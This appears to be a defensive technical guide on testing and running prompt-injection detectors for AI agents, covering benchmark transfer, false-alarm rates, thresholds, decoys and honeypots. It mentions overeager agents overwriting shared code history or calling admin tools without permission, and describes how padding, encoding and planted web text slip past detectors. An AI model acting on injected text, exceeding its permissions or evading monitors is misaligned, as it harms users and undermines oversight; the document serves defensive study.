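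Thresholds can fail for other reasons too. Another detector represented each step by the meaning of its text, so it could process a new tool name like any other input. When the team held out a whole field of work with all its tools, this detector still ranked attacks well, with AUROCs above 0.90. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three fields, and it caught only 34.5% and 62.0% of attacks in the other two.

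AgentDrift is an extreme test because its five fields share no tools. A similar test on AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the detectors with and without tool counts.

### Cues that the attacker controls

Holding out part of a dataset doesn't remove a cue that runs through all of it. In AgentDrift, tool outputs tend to be shorter in attacked traces, even at steps the attack didn't affect, which suggests that the difference comes from how the data was generated. The detectors above relied heavily on output length, which an attacker can change by writing more.

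Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted text. The share of attacks caught fell from 77.1% to 3.3% for the detector that used tool counts, from 68.2% to zero for the one that used tool sequences, and from 79.6% to 53.1% for the one that used the meaning of each step. The team did not check whether the longer texts would still hijack an agent, so the results show a weakness in the detectors but not a working attack.

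This test takes far less effort than running a simulated adversary, though it covers only the cues the builder thinks of.

### A new benchmark

The most severe split is to train a detector on one benchmark and test it on another. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded AgentDojo traces. As a control, they also trained each detector on AgentDojo and tested it on AgentDojo tasks left out of its training data.

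| AUROC on AgentDojo | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Tool sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Meaning of each step | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words in the trace | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the transferred detectors did better than guessing. The control shows that most of them could have learned the task. Without it, a builder wouldn't know whether the training data or the detector's design caused the failure.

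Both benchmarks contained wording that helped separate attacks from benign traces. The word "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's benign training traces but in fewer than 5% of its hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, a rule that looked for five fixed phrases from the attacks had an AUROC of 0.998. A word-based detector can therefore be nearly perfect on either benchmark and useless on the other. In Liu's comparison of 15 content detectors, rankings on one benchmark likewise poorly predicted rankings on another.

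AlignmentCheck, Meta's prompted judge, was not trained on either benchmark. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It never reads the tool output, so AgentDojo's stock phrases couldn't help it directly. These results are the study's best evidence that a detector can carry over to new agents, but Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it on that benchmark.

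A prompt can be overfitted to a benchmark, just as a trained detector can. Fomin tried four prompts for a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the prompt, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, and its false-positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 18.9%. A builder who tries many prompts and keeps the best one has in effect trained on the test set, so judges also need to be tested on held-out data.

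A detector that ranks attacks well can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sessions contain a successful attack. The detector with tool counts, which had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift, would flag about 15 of them along with 188 harmless sessions, a precision of 7.6%. The table gives the same calculation for other detectors.

| Detector | Benchmark | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
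|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and tool counts | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Tool sequence | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

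The 32.0% figure has a wide 95% interval, from 20% to 59%. Precision also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. The detector with tool counts had a precision of 11.7% against ordinary benign traces and 3.9% against hard negatives alone.

The study compares only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction, and AgentDojo supplied only 392 benign traces. The benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, methods of producing traces and definitions of a successful attack, so it is unclear from the results which difference caused the failure. No attacker adapted to the detectors, and the detector that used the meaning of each step was the team's own reconstruction of a published design. Even so, tests like this are often missing from other work. Of the eleven evaluations that the team reviewed, six included no test on a second benchmark or source. Attacks made up between 16% and 86% of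 the mixed test sets.

### Ten attack families

Suppose a builder has ten families of attack on an email agent, with 500 versions of each. The builder trains ten detectors, each on nine of the families, and tests each detector on the family it hasn't met. These invented results show what might happen:

| Held-out family | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Direct order | 98% |
| Fake system notice | 97% |
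| Replaced meeting link | 93% |
| Instruction hidden in an attachment | 92% |
| Order in another language | 90% |
| Polite request from a stranger | 88% |
| Lasting rule for the agent's memory | 85% |
| Instruction split across two emails | 64% |
| False statement of fact | 31% |
| Encoded instruction | 12% |

The average detection rate is 75%, but no family's rate is close to that. An attacker who tries all ten families will soon find that encoded instructions usually work. The builder should publish every row and show the worst case as prominently as the average.

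Real results can be just as uneven. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on twelve families of chat jailbreak. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' prompts, one detector caught an average of 74.2% of attacks on Llama 3 across the families. It caught only 0.2% of attacks in one family, in which the attacker adds a specially chosen string of characters to a request.

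The AUROC for that family was 0.918, but a detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92% of benign prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, yet a threshold that flags only 5% of benign prompts misses every attack. On Llama 2, detection of the same family increased from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

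Changing a detector to catch the attack family it detects worst can make it worse at catching others. The detector compares each prompt with stored examples, and the team replaced some of the malicious ones with examples that resembled the missed attacks. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose to 100%, but the average for the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the targeted family also fell. After any such change, the builder has to test every family again.

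### Why 5,000 attacks can amount to ten cases

The ten families contain 5,000 attacks, but the versions within a family tend to succeed or fail together, so most of them add little information. The 95% interval around the 75% average is therefore wider than the range of about 74% to 76% that 5,000 independent attacks would give.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends accounting for groups of related items when calculating uncertainty. If every item in a group gives the same result, the group counts as one observation. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for these groups tripled the margin of error.

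Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a standard approximation. If *n* is the number of attacks, *m* is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, the effective sample size is

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

In the example, ρ is about 0.46, so the effective sample size is 5,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.46), or about 22. It would stay at about 22 even with ten times as many versions of each attack, so only adding new families would raise it much.

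An interval based on the ten family rates runs from roughly 53% to 97%. Even this interval is approximate, because there are only ten rates and they vary widely. In simulations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that standard intervals are unreliable for small tests with grouped questions. Of the methods it compared, only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every sample size.

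Ten held-out attack families provide only ten cases for judging whether the detector can handle a new kind of attack. Suppose it caught at least 80% of the attacks in each family, and let *q* be the share of all families on which it would do worse than that. If the ten were a random sample, the chance of drawing none of the worse families would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until *q* reaches 26%. The detector could therefore reach 80% on all ten families and still fall below it on a quarter of new ones. Bringing that figure below 5% would take 59 families. Attackers don't choose families at random, so the real risk could be higher.

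### A test protocol

A builder can combine these tests as follows:

1. Group the attacks into families by method before training anything. Keep translations, paraphrases and reformatted copies with the original. "Indirect injection" is too broad to be a family, since Fomin's probe was 63% accurate on one dataset of that kind and 99% on another.
2. Hold out one family at a time. Also hold out some tasks and tools, together with their benign sessions, and report the tool coverage.
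3. Set the threshold without using the test data. Report the false-positive rate on the held-out benign sessions, with hard negatives shown separately.
4. Run crude word and length classifiers on the same splits to look for giveaways.
5. Change the length, language and encoding of the attacks, and run the agent to check that they still work. Make the same changes to harmless text.
6. Test once on a complete benchmark that played no part in development. Train another copy of the detector within that benchmark as a control.
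7. Report the result for every family, the number of separate attacks behind it, and the worst case.

The deployed detector will normally train on all ten families. The held-out results come from ten slightly different detectors, so they only estimate how the deployed one will handle an eleventh family. They also lose their value once the builder uses them to improve the detector. For example, if the builder adds encoded attacks to the training data because the detector missed them, later scores on encoded attacks no longer measure how it handles something new, and the builder needs another family to test that.

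## Set the alarm threshold when the attack rate is unknown

How well an alarm threshold works depends on the false-positive rate, the detection rate and the attack rate. Developers can measure only the false-positive rate from benign traffic alone. The detection rate depends on attacks that nobody has written yet, and tests on held-out attack families give only a rough estimate of it. The attack rate depends on how many people decide to attack the agent, which can change within a week.

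Before launch, a builder can therefore hold false alarms to a chosen level, but has to make assumptions about the rest.

### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed that false alarms limit an intrusion detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do. If π is the attack rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

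precision = π*D* / [π*D* + (1 − π)*F*]

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 sessions, 10 of which contain an attack. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.4% raises 8 correct alarms and about 400 false ones. The table compares this detector with three others.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
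| 80% | 0.4% | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 100% | 0.4% | 10 | 400 | 2% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 40% | 0.01% | 4 | 10 | 29% |

Catching every attack would hardly change the precision, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 44%. Abbasi and colleagues reported precisions of 5% to 32% in their tests, but they assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, 200 times the rate here.

Axelsson's example was a small computer network that produced a million log records a day and had two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even with perfect detection, the false-positive rate had to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for 66% of alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% were real. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

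Axelsson had to guess the number of intrusions and had no experimental data on how security staff respond to false alarms. Studies of people who run power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. This matters less if, as in Anthropic's system, most false alarms lead only to a retry.

The builder can't infer the attack rate from the number of alarms either. In the first row of the table, the ten attacks raise the expected total from about 400 alarms to 408. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 20 by chance, so the builder couldn't tell from the total whether there had been ten attacks or none.

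### False alarms add up over a session

A detector that checks every tool output has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it flags 1% of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 20 is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

To keep the false alarm rate at 1% per session, the builder would need a rate of about 0.05% per output. This calculation assumes errors are independent, so it often overstates how many sessions have a false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster, because one unusual mailbox can set off the detector several times. The increase from outputs to tasks can still be large. In Liu's tests, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of benign AgentDojo outputs but blocked 59.8% of tasks.

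Choosing a false-alarm rate is easier once the builder has decided what an alarm should do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turns to the user only after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A builder using that design would want to know how often the detector blocks a harmless action and how often a harmless session reaches either limit.

### A threshold from ranked benign scores

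Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold with a known false-positive rate. The builder scores *n* benign sessions that played no part in training, called the calibration set. A new session with score *s* then gets a p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration sessions that score at least *s*) / (*n* + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if *p* is no greater than the target rate, α.

With 999 benign calibration sessions and a target of 1%, the detector flags a new session only if its score exceeds the tenth-highest calibration score. If the new session is benign and comparable to the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten.

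*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) points out that this guarantee is largely independent of how the detector calculates its scores. The guarantee also doesn't show that the detector works. A detector that gave every session a random score would meet the 1% target but catch only 1% of attacks.

With *n* benign sessions for calibration, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a target false-alarm rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 sessions. The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets a builder might have drawn, a limitation that *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) examines. With 999 sessions and a 1% target, the true false-alarm rate for a single threshold will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 9,999 sessions, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

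To control false alarms over a whole session, the builder can rank each session's highest score instead of the scores of individual outputs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this technique to predict robot failures. It sets the threshold from the highest score in each successful run, so the limit on false alarms applies to the whole run, however many checks it contains. For an agent, the false alarm rate would still be an average over short and long sessions, and long sessions would have a higher rate than that average.

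All of this assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration sessions and the new harmless session could swap places without changing the probability of the data. In practice, they should come from the same mix of users, tasks, tools and models. The assumption often fails:

- **Related cases.** Outputs from one session tend to resemble each other, as versions of one attack do. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) gives a similar warning about successive measurements from a robot.
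- **Changes over time.** The same robotics study warns that the guarantee does not strictly hold once operators' behaviour or the surroundings change. For an agent, a new tool can have the same effect, as it did for the detectors trained on AgentDrift.
- **A different model.** *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) used only legitimate replies to set the threshold of a detector that checks agents' replies. On new legitimate replies, it raised 15 false alarms out of 192 when the agent used GPT-6 Luna and 69 out of 192 when it used GPT-6.1 Sol. A builder should therefore measure the rate again for each model the agent uses.

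A looser method is to choose whichever threshold meets the target on the calibration data. *SearchInject* (2026), which protects search systems from planted pages, did this with a target of removing at most 0.5% of clean results. The chosen threshold removed 0.498% of them and caught 80.4% of the planted pages in the same data. As the paper notes, this method doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold on new data. The calibration set also counted a document once for every search that returned it, so it had fewer independent cases than its size suggests.

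Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) find that unnoticed attacks in the calibration set usually cause the detector to miss more attacks, not to raise more false alarms. Someone can read the highest-scoring calibration sessions and remove any that contain an attack. The harmless ones have to stay, however strange they look, because removing them would lower the threshold and produce more false alarms.

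### What a perfect record proves

It is a mistake to conclude that a detector's false-positive rate is zero because it raised no false alarms in a test. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) discusses the same mistake among surgeons who reported operations without complications. By the rule of three, if an event doesn't occur in *n* independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/*n*.

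The rule follows from the chance of seeing no events in *n* trials, which is (1 − *F*)ⁿ if the true rate is *F*. Setting this chance to 5% gives *F* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

With no false alarms in 3,000 benign sessions, the true false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 0.1%. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, that would mean 100 false alarms and 8 correct ones, a precision of 7%. The builder would need 30,000 benign sessions without a false alarm to lower the limit to 0.01%. One false alarm in 3,000 sessions would raise it from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

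The cases have to be independent here too. If the 3,000 cases are outputs from 150 sessions, the safest limit is 3/150, or 2% of sessions.

If a detector misses none of 300 independent synthetic attacks, its miss rate is probably below 1%, but only for attacks from that generator.

### Detection at strict limits

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) were among the first to evaluate injection detectors at very low false-positive rates. They trained classifiers on 20,000 prompts, about half of which contained injections, and tested them on roughly 24,000 prompts from other datasets. The table shows the share of attacks caught at each false-positive rate.

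| Detector | AUROC | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, based on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield, based on DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | – |
| Meta's PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |

The best detector has an almost perfect AUROC but misses about a third of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The DeBERTa version had no usable threshold at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. PromptGuard has a higher AUROC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Meta reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at that rate in its own tests, so the detection rate at the same false-positive rate can change greatly with the data.

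These early benchmark figures are probably optimistic, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. They say they should have used their validation set instead, but that set had only about 1,000 prompts. If half were benign, a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.2%, so the set would be too small to check a 0.1% limit.

The results at the strictest limit are also noisy. A rate of 0.05% on 24,000 prompts is at most 12 false alarms, even if every prompt were benign. At that limit, the Llama version caught 50.7% of attacks after training on 5,000 prompts and 47.5% after training on 20,000, although the extra data had helped at the looser limits. The study left out tool calls, so it doesn't show how well the detectors would work on an agent's traffic.

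*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) likewise found detectors that ranked attacks well overall but missed many when few false positives were allowed. It suggests that poorly calibrated scores may be one cause, and mentions temperature scaling as a possible remedy. Temperature scaling divides a detector's raw output by a constant, which makes overconfident scores less extreme. In a two-class detector, however, it doesn't change the order of the scores, so the detector catches the same attacks at any given false-positive rate. To catch more, the builder has to improve the ranking with better training data or a better model.

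Better-calibrated scores are still useful to a builder who wants to treat them as probabilities.

### Correcting a score for the attack rate

A detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign examples learns to expect an attack half the time. Its score of 0.99 may be a sound probability for data with that mix, but it's far too high for an agent that seldom meets an attack. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), describe this problem and a correction for it. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent formula, which is simplest in terms of odds. If π₀ is the share of attacks in the training data and π the share in use, then

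new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

With balanced training data, π₀ is 0.5 and the last term equals 1. A score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, and the correction changes it as follows:

| Assumed attack rate | Corrected probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |

When the eventual attack rate is unknown, Elkan recommends training on equal numbers of attack and benign examples, since the builder can correct for the actual rate later. The correction formula works for any mix of the two, though, so a builder with few attack examples can keep the extra benign ones.

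The correction assumes that only the attack rate changes. Both the attacks and the benign traffic after deployment have to resemble the training data, which is doubtful for a new agent. The original scores also have to be accurate probabilities. Biswas's detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of 1% or less, and no correction for the attack rate would fix that.

### Weighing missed attacks against false alarms

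With a corrected probability *p*, the builder can choose the threshold by cost. If a missed attack costs *M* and a false alarm costs *A*, raising an alarm is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the detector should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.1%. For a detector trained on balanced data, this means a threshold of 0.91 on the original score if one session in 10,000 is an attack, and 0.99 if one in 100,000 is.

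The builder doesn't know which of those rates is right, but can compare thresholds across a range of them. *Cost Curves* (Drummond and Holte, 2005) plots each threshold as a straight line, with the attack rate on the horizontal axis and the expected cost on the vertical axis. At any attack rate, the best threshold is the one whose line is lowest.

The table below shows the same comparison as expected loss per 100,000 inputs checked, using the detection rates of the Llama version of PromptShield. A false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a missed attack as 1,000.

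| False-positive rate | 1 attack in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,199 | 1,520 | 1,052 | 1,005 |
| 0.5% | 12,700 | 1,720 | 622 | 512 |
| 0.1% | 34,770 | 3,567 | 447 | 135 |
| 0.05% | 52,520 | 5,297 | 575 | 102 |
| No detector | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the loosest threshold costs the least, even with its 1,000 false alarms. If one in 100,000 is an attack, the 0.1% threshold is best. At one in a million, the detector isn't quite worth running at these costs.

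Suppose the builder thinks the true attack rate lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The 0.5% threshold is the safer choice for this range. It doesn't give the lowest loss at either end, but its loss is never more than about 200 units above that of the best choice. With the 0.1% threshold, the excess could reach 2,000 units. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related approach for medical tests, averaging the losses over a limited range of plausible rates.

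These costs assume that PromptShield's detection rates hold for future attacks. If the detector caught only half as many attacks at every threshold, the best threshold would be the one for half the attack rate. Lowering the threshold would then catch fewer additional attacks for each extra false alarm, so expecting to miss more attacks is not a reason to lower it.

The harm from a missed attack also depends on what the agent is about to do. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the full amount of any fraudulent card payment it approves, so it should be more suspicious of large payments. An agent's detector could use a lower threshold for sending money or deleting files than for adding a calendar event. Elkan also warns against measuring losses from different baselines. For example, if an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm, that time should be counted for correct alarms as well as false ones.

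### Anthropic's figures for Claude Code

The table gives the error rates Anthropic published for the two-stage action detector in Claude Code's auto mode, with 95% intervals that assume independent cases.

| Test data | Error | First stage alone | Both stages | Interval for both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
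| 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle out data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

The 17% and 5.7% miss rates come from different kinds of behaviour, which test the detector differently. An overeager agent asked to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) might overwrite the code's shared history. In most of the misses on real actions that Anthropic examined, the detector identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

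The synthetic cases involved actions such as posting private data to an outside address, often in disguised form. The detector had to recognize these actions despite the disguise, but there was usually no partly relevant user request that could mislead it. A builder could find out how much of the gap comes from using synthetic data by also testing synthetic overeager actions and real attempts to smuggle out data.

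The 52 cases may also be unrepresentative because they don't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Neither set contains real hijackings, so the miss rate for those is unknown.

On the real data, adding the second stage prevents about 8 wrongful blocks per 100 harmless actions but lets through about 10 more of every 100 dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would be worth using unless missing a dangerous action did more than about 800 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. The miss rates come from only 52 cases, so the true ratio could be very different.

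A second detection stage can remove false alarms without losing detections. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested language models as detectors of injections in legal contracts. When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed everything that the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 had flagged, the false-positive rate fell to 0.00% and the detection rate stayed at 90.0%. Accepting only the alarms that Haiku was at least 95% confident about instead left a false-positive rate of 0.53% and cut the detection rate to 84.4%. Adding a second model worked better than raising the threshold, at least for contracts.

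Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later test of auto mode in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the detector more information about its surroundings, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Apollo had kept from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic.

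In another test, by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempted injections succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the detector, because only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without it. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. By the rule of three, no successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% in similar scenarios.

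The payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions include a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful, but false alarms could produce the same figure. If the false-positive rate is 0.4% per action, a harmless session with 26 independent checks has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. Someone would have to review the blocks to find out how many were justified.

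## Run the detector and retrain it when real attacks arrive

When a detector launches, its builder doesn't yet know how often it will raise false alarms on real users' sessions or how many real attacks it will catch. The builder can measure the false alarm rate after a few weeks of use. Learning how many attacks the detector catches takes much longer, because attacks are rare and a missed attack raises no alarm for anyone to investigate.

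### Log alarms before acting on them

At first, the operator can run the detector on real sessions and log its alarms without letting it block anything. If the builder chose a threshold to flag 0.4% of sessions and the detector flags 2%, the calibration sessions probably didn't resemble real traffic. The builder can then correct the threshold before the detector interrupts anyone's work. The operator can also see from the log whether the agent obeyed any injected text, because the agent carries on after an alarm. Once the detector starts blocking, the operator has to replay blocked content in a test account to find that out.

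While the detector only logs suspected attacks, it doesn't stop real ones. The operator should therefore keep any protections that don't depend on the detector, such as asking the user to confirm a payment, and decide in advance when the logging period will end. The detector can start by blocking the most harmful actions, such as sending files outside the company, and then block others if the false-alarm rate is low enough.

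The log should contain everything needed to run a later detector on the same sessions, including the score of every session, the original tool outputs, and the versions of the agent's model and the detector. The operator can then search for earlier cases of a newly discovered injection, as Bilge and Dumitras did for zero-day attacks. Privacy rules may limit how long the operator can keep these records. If the limit is short, the operator would lose the records of the start of any attack that had run unnoticed for months.

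### Review sessions that raised no alarm

Reading the flagged sessions shows how many alarms are false, but not how many attacks the detector missed. To estimate that, someone has to read unflagged sessions as well. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 sessions as follows:

| Detector's score | Sessions | Reviewed | Attacks found | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 400 | 400 | 8 | 8 |
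| Just below it | 1,600 | 400 | 3 | 12 |
| Low | 98,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewers read a quarter of the sessions just below the threshold and found three attacks, so that group probably contains about 12. By this estimate, the detector caught 8 of 20 attacks, or 40%.

That figure is very uncertain because of the last row. By the rule of three, finding no attacks in 600 sessions is compatible with a rate of up to 0.5%, or 490 attacks among the low-scoring sessions. The true detection rate could then be below 2%. To lower the limit from 490 attacks to 10, reviewers would have to read 29,400 low-scoring sessions and find no attacks.

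Few operators can do that, so they need a way to choose which sessions to read. Reading only those that score just below the threshold isn't enough, because Biswas's detectors gave very low scores to most of the attacks they missed. A second detector of a different kind can help. For example, if the main detector scans content, a prompted judge can pick out low-scoring sessions in which the agent did something the user hadn't asked for. Reviewers should also read some sessions chosen at random, in case both detectors miss the same attacks. Operators can mix a few known attacks into the sample to measure how many the reviewers miss.

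### Plant decoys

Decoys are files, credentials or tools that no legitimate task should need, so any use of one suggests an attack. For an email agent, a decoy might be an invented employee's tax return. Security staff call decoy data a honeytoken and a decoy system a honeypot.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, place fake passwords and access keys in an agent's context. They generate these from the character patterns of real ones, so that an attacker can't easily pick out the fakes by their length or first few letters. If the model can read *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and the attacker steals one at random, the chance of an alarm is

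*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the detector overlooks a stolen decoy. With two real credentials, eight decoys and a β of 5%, this is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. If the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials and the model sees only decoys, *m* is zero and the chance rises to 95%.

The formula fails if something in the context shows which credential is real. Chauhan and Revankar's detector caught every stolen decoy without a false alarm, but they tested it on only a small set of scenarios. They also left out credentials that an agent passes in a tool call's arguments, which is how a hijacked email agent would probably send them. A builder would need to search those arguments too.

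*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes decoy tools with names such as "admin_shell" and "system_key_dump". It argues that any call to one confirms an injection with 100% precision, which assumes that no harmless request would lead an agent to call it. But an overeager agent that lacks permission for a task might try "admin_shell" on its own, and a user who asks for every tax document in the company would set off the decoy tax return. The logging period is a good time to count such cases.

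Some decoys catch a different kind of attacker. *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* explains how to add a fake tool server to an agent's settings. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools.) An alarm from the fake server suggests that an intruder has already broken into the developer's computer and is looking through the settings. These kinds of decoys would not catch an injection that only distorts a summary.

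### What honeypots have caught

Published honeypots mostly imitate the servers that models and tools run on. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (*OllamaDrama*, 2026) built one that looks like Ollama, a popular program for running language models, but doesn't run a model. They ran four copies for 84 days from June 2026 and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

About 79% of the requests only asked for information about the server and its models. Most prompts were trivial, such as arithmetic questions, and were probably meant to check that a model was working. Among the few visitors who went further, some offered the model tools for reading and writing files, apparently to use it as an agent. Others tried to create models with hidden instructions to beg users for Bitcoin, and one tried to create a model instructed to send user data to an outside address.

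The number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers, because one address sent 63,690 of them. Some visitors may also have been harmless, since research companies routinely scan the internet for open servers.

A decoy tool server attracted more determined attackers. According to OffSeq's threat-feed entry *AI-Native security platform*, researchers left the MCP server open to anyone between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, and 24 exploited it. They ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and searched the store of secrets 248 times. Attackers later used three stolen credentials against a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run language models.

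In an earlier honeypot study, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) looked for AI agents among attackers by planting prompt injections in a decoy login server and timing responses. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attacks, of which eight may have come from AI agents. Such agents can also learn to avoid honeypots. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attacking agents skip machines they suspect are decoys.

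These records show what attackers look for on a server, but they contain few examples of text planted for somebody else's agent to read, because the attackers connected to the server directly. To collect such examples, a builder could run a real email agent on a decoy mailbox, publish the address where spammers will find it, and keep the agent's outgoing messages inside the test system. This would produce complete traces of real injections, although attackers who target particular companies might never write to the mailbox.

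### Injections on the open web

Khodayari and colleagues found their 15,387 injections on 2,042 websites and sorted them by apparent aim. Some had more than one:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
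| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

Many of these injections come from website owners defending their pages against automated visitors. Just 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and the most common one, an order to return random numbers, accounts for 23%. About 87% are invisible to a person viewing the page. Roughly half sit in HTTP headers, which web servers send with a page but browsers don't display.

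Google repeated its search on several monthly archives of the web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archives vary in size from 2 to 3 billion pages, which could explain part of the rise if Google didn't correct for it. Google found commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but considered them unlikely to work. It did not find significant use of the advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

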